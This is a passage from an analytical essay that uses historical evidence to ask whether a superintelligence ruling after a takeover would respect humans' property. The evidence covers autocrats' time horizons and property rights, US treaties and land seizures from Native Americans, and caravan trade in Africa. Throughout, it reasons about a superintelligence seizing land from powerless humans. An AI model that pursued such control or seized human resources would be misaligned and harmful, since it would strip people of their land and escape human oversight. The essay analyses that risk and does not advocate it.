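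Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely shout "long live the king". He thinks it also partly explains why dynasties were so common, even though a king's son was hardly ever the most talented candidate, because a king who cares about his heirs looks further ahead. Martin McGuire and Olson extended the theory in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). As Leeson summarises the result in *Trading with Bandits* (2007), a patient ruler with a stable and encompassing interest in people's output can make more by governing them than by raiding them occasionally.

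But Olson doesn't think subjects can rely on this. No court can overrule an autocrat, and any autocrat may start to fear for his position, so his promises are never completely credible. Olson claims there has never been a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who always respected their subjects' property. He attributes lasting protection to independent courts, which could not restrain a superintelligence after the handover.

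### Whether long-serving autocrats seize less

Clague, Keefer and colleagues, including Olson, tested the theory on data from 1969 to 1990 in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996). They counted a government as an autocracy if it had no competitively elected leader and at most a partly effective legislature. Their sample leaves out most communist countries.

Researchers couldn't observe how long a ruler expected to last, so they used the time he had already been in power. Data on coups from 1948 to 1982 suggest that this is a reasonable substitute. The chance of a coup attempt was 32 per cent in an autocrat's first year and 20 per cent in his second, but below 10 per cent in most years after the sixth. If the risk stayed at 32 per cent a year and every attempt succeeded, even a perfectly patient ruler would gain by seizing anything that brought him less than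 32 per cent of its value a year. Because the risk falls over time, he has reason to seize less than that.

No single statistic captures how safe people's property is, so Clague and colleagues used six:

- two sets of ratings that firms sold to foreign investors, covering risks such as expropriation and broken contracts
- bankers' ratings of the risk that a government would default on its debts
- inflation, which a government can use to take value from anyone who holds its currency
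- the extra price of foreign currency on the black market
- the share of money that people keep in banks instead of in cash, which tends to be low where they fear losing their deposits

The table shows how many of these measures improved as a leader or group stayed in power longer. All the comparisons control for income per person.

| Comparison | Measures that improved with time in power | Statistically significant improvements |
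|---|---|---|
| Autocrats compared with one another | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| Autocrats within the same country | 6 of 6 | 5 |
| Ruling families, parties or other groups within the same country | 6 of 6 | 5 |
| Elected leaders within the same country | 2 of 6 | 1 |
| Autocrats, allowing for the final length of each reign | 5 of 6 | 3 |

The results for elected leaders support Olson's theory. Courts and legislatures limit what these leaders can seize, so their time horizons should matter less. The effect of time horizons was also weaker for autocrats who faced a partly effective legislature.

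The results for ruling groups are the closest comparison to a superintelligence that doesn't age. When a king's son or a party colleague takes over peacefully, the ruler changes but the group may still plan for the long term. Within countries, five of the six measures improved more with the group's time in power than with the individual ruler's.

These effects are modest. On one of the investor ratings, which runs from 0 to 50, a country with an income of $2,500 a head in 1980 has a predicted score of 16.7 if its autocrat has ruled for two years, 18.8 after ten years and 20.1 after 25. Time in power, income and the date together explain only about a tenth of the differences between autocrats on this rating.

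Respecting property might also keep a ruler in power longer, perhaps because the economy does well and fewer people want to overthrow him. To test for this reverse causation, Clague and colleagues checked whether property rights were more closely related to a ruler's time in power one year later than to his time in power one year earlier. They found no clear difference, but the test is weak because the two figures differ by only two years within a single reign.

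The comparison with elected leaders is better evidence. Voters can reward good policies more directly than soldiers can, so reverse causation should produce a stronger link for elected leaders. But within countries, the link was weaker for them on five of the six measures. Clague and colleagues also argue that reverse causation could hide part of the effect, since an insecure autocrat may stay in power longer by seizing property to pay his troops.

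Another of their tests gives less support to the theory. They predicted each autocrat's time in power from his age when he took over and how long his predecessor had lasted, which his own policies could hardly have affected. These explained only 12 per cent of the variation in time in power. When they used the predictions instead of actual time in power, only inflation was still significantly better under autocrats expected to last longer, and the share of money held in banks was significantly lower.

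The data are consistent with Olson's theory, but they don't establish that expecting a longer future made autocrats seize less. They are also weak evidence of how rulers treat powerless people, because foreign investors can take their money elsewhere and their own governments may protect them. A ruler could earn a good rating from investors while driving a poor minority off its land.

### When the United States bought land and when it fought for it

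Olson's ruler wants people to keep producing, so he has a reason to leave them some of what they produce. Settlers in North America mostly wanted land, which was useful to them without the people who lived on it. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) examines when white settlers and Native Americans negotiated over land and when they fought.

According to The American Conservative, they argue that the choice between fighting and bargaining depended on what each option cost. Better weapons on one side made fighting more likely, while clear land rights that other tribes recognised made bargaining easier.

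Suppose a tribe's land is worth 100 to settlers, who would lose 60 in lives and money by seizing it. They would rather buy it at any price below 60. If their expected losses from fighting fall to 10, they will pay at most 10, and the tribe may refuse to sell for so little.

According to an article summarized by the International Center for Law & Economics, treaties with Native Americans were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830. War then became the main way of settling disputes as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* cites a similar count, in which treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The Independent Institute reports that Native Americans had received about $800 million for their land by the twentieth century.

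Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the creation of a standing army. Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to look for a peaceful solution. A standing army fought for them. The army may also have had its own reasons to fight. According to a review of Anderson's later book, also from the Independent Institute, he claims that wars increased after the Civil War because a standing army needed someone to fight.

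This explanation doesn't depend on patience. By the 1870s, the United States had survived a civil war and had at least as much reason to expect a long future as in the 1790s, but it fought more and negotiated less. If a longer time horizon made the government more restrained, the falling cost of war outweighed that effect.

When the government bought land, it did not necessarily pay a fair price. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that it used its military superiority to pay less. In the example above, the most that settlers will pay falls as the cost of fighting falls, and it reaches zero when the owners cannot fight. A superintelligence would therefore pay powerless humans nothing for their land unless it wanted something else from them.

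In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the European powers that broke treaties were, from their own perspective, in the last round of a game, because the tribes could no longer retaliate and the Europeans had no spotless reputation to protect. This is only partly right. The United States went on making treaties with other tribes until 1871, and those tribes could hear how it had treated their neighbours. The game had further rounds, but being trusted in them was worth too little to prevent the betrayals.

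### The Black Hills

In 1868 the United States signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie with the Sioux and other tribes, after a war with the Lakota Sioux over a trail through their hunting grounds. The army agreed to abandon its forts along the trail. The treaty reserved a large territory for the Sioux, including the Black Hills in what is now South Dakota. They could give up more land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed.

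In 1874 an army expedition led by George Custer found gold in the hills, and miners rushed in. The government tried to buy the land, but the Sioux refused to sell, and President Ulysses Grant stopped using the army to keep miners out. War followed in 1876. Congress then cut off food rations, which many Sioux had come to depend on, until the Sioux gave up the hills. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed the new agreement, but Congress made it law in February 1877.

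The gold suddenly made G much larger, just as a boom increases what a firm can gain by cheating in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. Peace was the main benefit of keeping the treaty, and it was worth less once the army could win a war and many of the Sioux depended on rations.

The Homestake mine in the Black Hills, however, operated until 2002, so the seized land produced income for well over a century rather than just during a boom. A government that cared more about the twentieth century could therefore have wanted the land even more.

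In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the Black Hills and owed compensation. The award was the land's 1877 value of $17.1 million plus simple interest at 5 per cent a year, about $105 million in total. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back.

A penalty that arrives 103 years after the act deters only a very patient government. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, $105 million due in 1980 was worth about $700,000 in 1877, or 4 per cent of the land's value. At 0.1 per cent, it was worth about $95 million. With the land valued at its 1877 price, the penalty would have outweighed the gain only at a discount rate below about 1.8 per cent, and even then it could have deterred the government only if the government had foreseen it.

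### A promise that was cheap to keep

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that some European powers mostly kept their treaties and that some of the tribes concerned still exist. The US federal government has largely kept the Treaty of Canandaigua, which it signed in 1794 with the Six Nations of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois. At the time, it was fighting other tribes in the Ohio country and wanted the Six Nations to stay out of the war.

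The treaty recognised the Six Nations' lands and promised them goods worth $4,500 a year. The federal government still sends cloth every year. The treaty set the payment in dollars, so inflation has made it trivial for the government. The Six Nations value the cloth mainly as evidence that the treaty is still in force.

The promise about land was harder to keep. In the 1960s the government built the Kinzua Dam, which flooded about 10,000 acres belonging to the Seneca, one of the Six Nations, despite their objection that this broke the treaty. A superintelligence might likewise keep making a small fixed payment to humans long after taking land it found a use for, so its record of payments would be poor evidence that their land was safe.

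### Trading on credit with armed caravans

Leeson describes weak people who protected themselves without a treaty. In the late nineteenth century, traders travelled through west central Africa in caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, to buy ivory, beeswax and rubber for export. They controlled the supply of guns and could leave quickly after a raid. The villagers who produced these goods had few guns and could not easily move. Refusing to trade with a caravan that had robbed them would not stop it from robbing them again.

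Villagers instead stored little and asked for payment in advance, as humans do in Thompson's case of a single encounter. The caravan paid for ivory that nobody had yet collected and came back for it months or years later. Villagers usually asked for goods they would quickly use up, such as alcohol and tobacco, so that the caravan couldn't take its payment back. Once the villagers were in its debt, the caravan also had a reason to keep them alive and protect them from other raiders.

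This worked less well for villages with more to steal. Suppose trade on credit will bring a caravan 10 when the goods arrive, while staying at home would bring it 4. If a village has only 2 worth stealing, the caravan will trade as long as its discount factor for the wait is above 0.4. If the village has cattle or slaves worth 8, the factor must be above 0.8. If they are worth more than 10, no caravan will trade.

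Villages with more to steal therefore charged caravans for permission to trade. In the example, a caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 values trade at 9 and a raid at 8, so it would pay up to 1 for permission. Payments from patient caravans helped make up for what impatient ones stole.

Leeson bases his account on reports by about 20 European travellers. Credit agreements rarely appear in the sources for the first half of the nineteenth century, when slaves were a major export. Credit agreements became common after Portugal banned the slave trade in Angola in 1836 and abolished slavery there in 1858. This fits his theory, because villagers could leave rubber in the forest until someone had paid for it but could not do the same with people. By the end of the century, Angola was exporting close to $4 million a year in legal goods from the remote interior.

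A simpler explanation for the credit is that people who spend months gathering rubber may need payment in advance even if nobody is likely to rob them. The travellers' reports show that caravans gave credit, but not how many raids this prevented.

A stronger party that stays can also force people to produce. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium controlled from 1885 to 1908, his agents held women hostage until the men of their village brought in enough wild rubber. This rubber, too, was hard to steal until someone collected it. Credit protected villagers from raiders who came and went, but a superintelligence that controlled the Earth would be more like Leopold's agents.

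### Where the comparison with a superintelligence fails

Some differences between historical rulers and a superintelligence make the record too pessimistic a guide to how a superintelligence would behave. Even a secure autocrat can expect only a few more decades in power, while a superintelligence might expect to last for millions of years. In Clague and colleagues' equation for the 50-point investor rating, each doubling of an autocrat's time in power adds just under one point. Going from 25 years to 25,000 would raise the predicted score from 20.1 to about 29.4. No human reign could last long enough to test whether the pattern continues that far.

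States last longer than rulers, but the officials who act for them often serve only briefly. Grant signed the law that took the Black Hills four days before he left office, so later presidents dealt with most of the consequences. A superintelligence that made its own decisions and expected to live with the results would have more reason to consider them. It might also lack the contempt for foreign peoples that made it easier for some governments to break promises.

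Other differences make the record too hopeful a guide to how a superintelligence would behave. Some rulers have kept promises out of honour or pity, which a system that cared nothing for humans would lack. Autocrats also depend on their officers, who, as Clague and colleagues point out, obey largely because each expects the others to obey. If enough of them change their minds, the autocrat falls. Some of the restraint that seems to come from patience may therefore come from fear of revolt, and a superintelligence with its own robots would not depend on officers who could revolt.

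The surviving cases are a biased sample. Peoples who were wiped out before anyone made a treaty with them don't appear in a count of broken treaties. The Treaty of Canandaigua is easy to find partly because the Six Nations survived and still receive cloth under it. Rulers who respected property but soon lost power contribute little to the evidence on long reigns, and some of those who lasted may have been lucky.

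Rulers who lived off taxes needed the people who paid them. Olson notes that hunter-gatherer bands had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to justify the effort of guarding him. A superintelligence whose machines did all its work would have as little use for human labour, but it might still want the land. Native Americans are therefore a closer comparison than a king's taxpayers, and the United States took their land even though it expected to last as a country.
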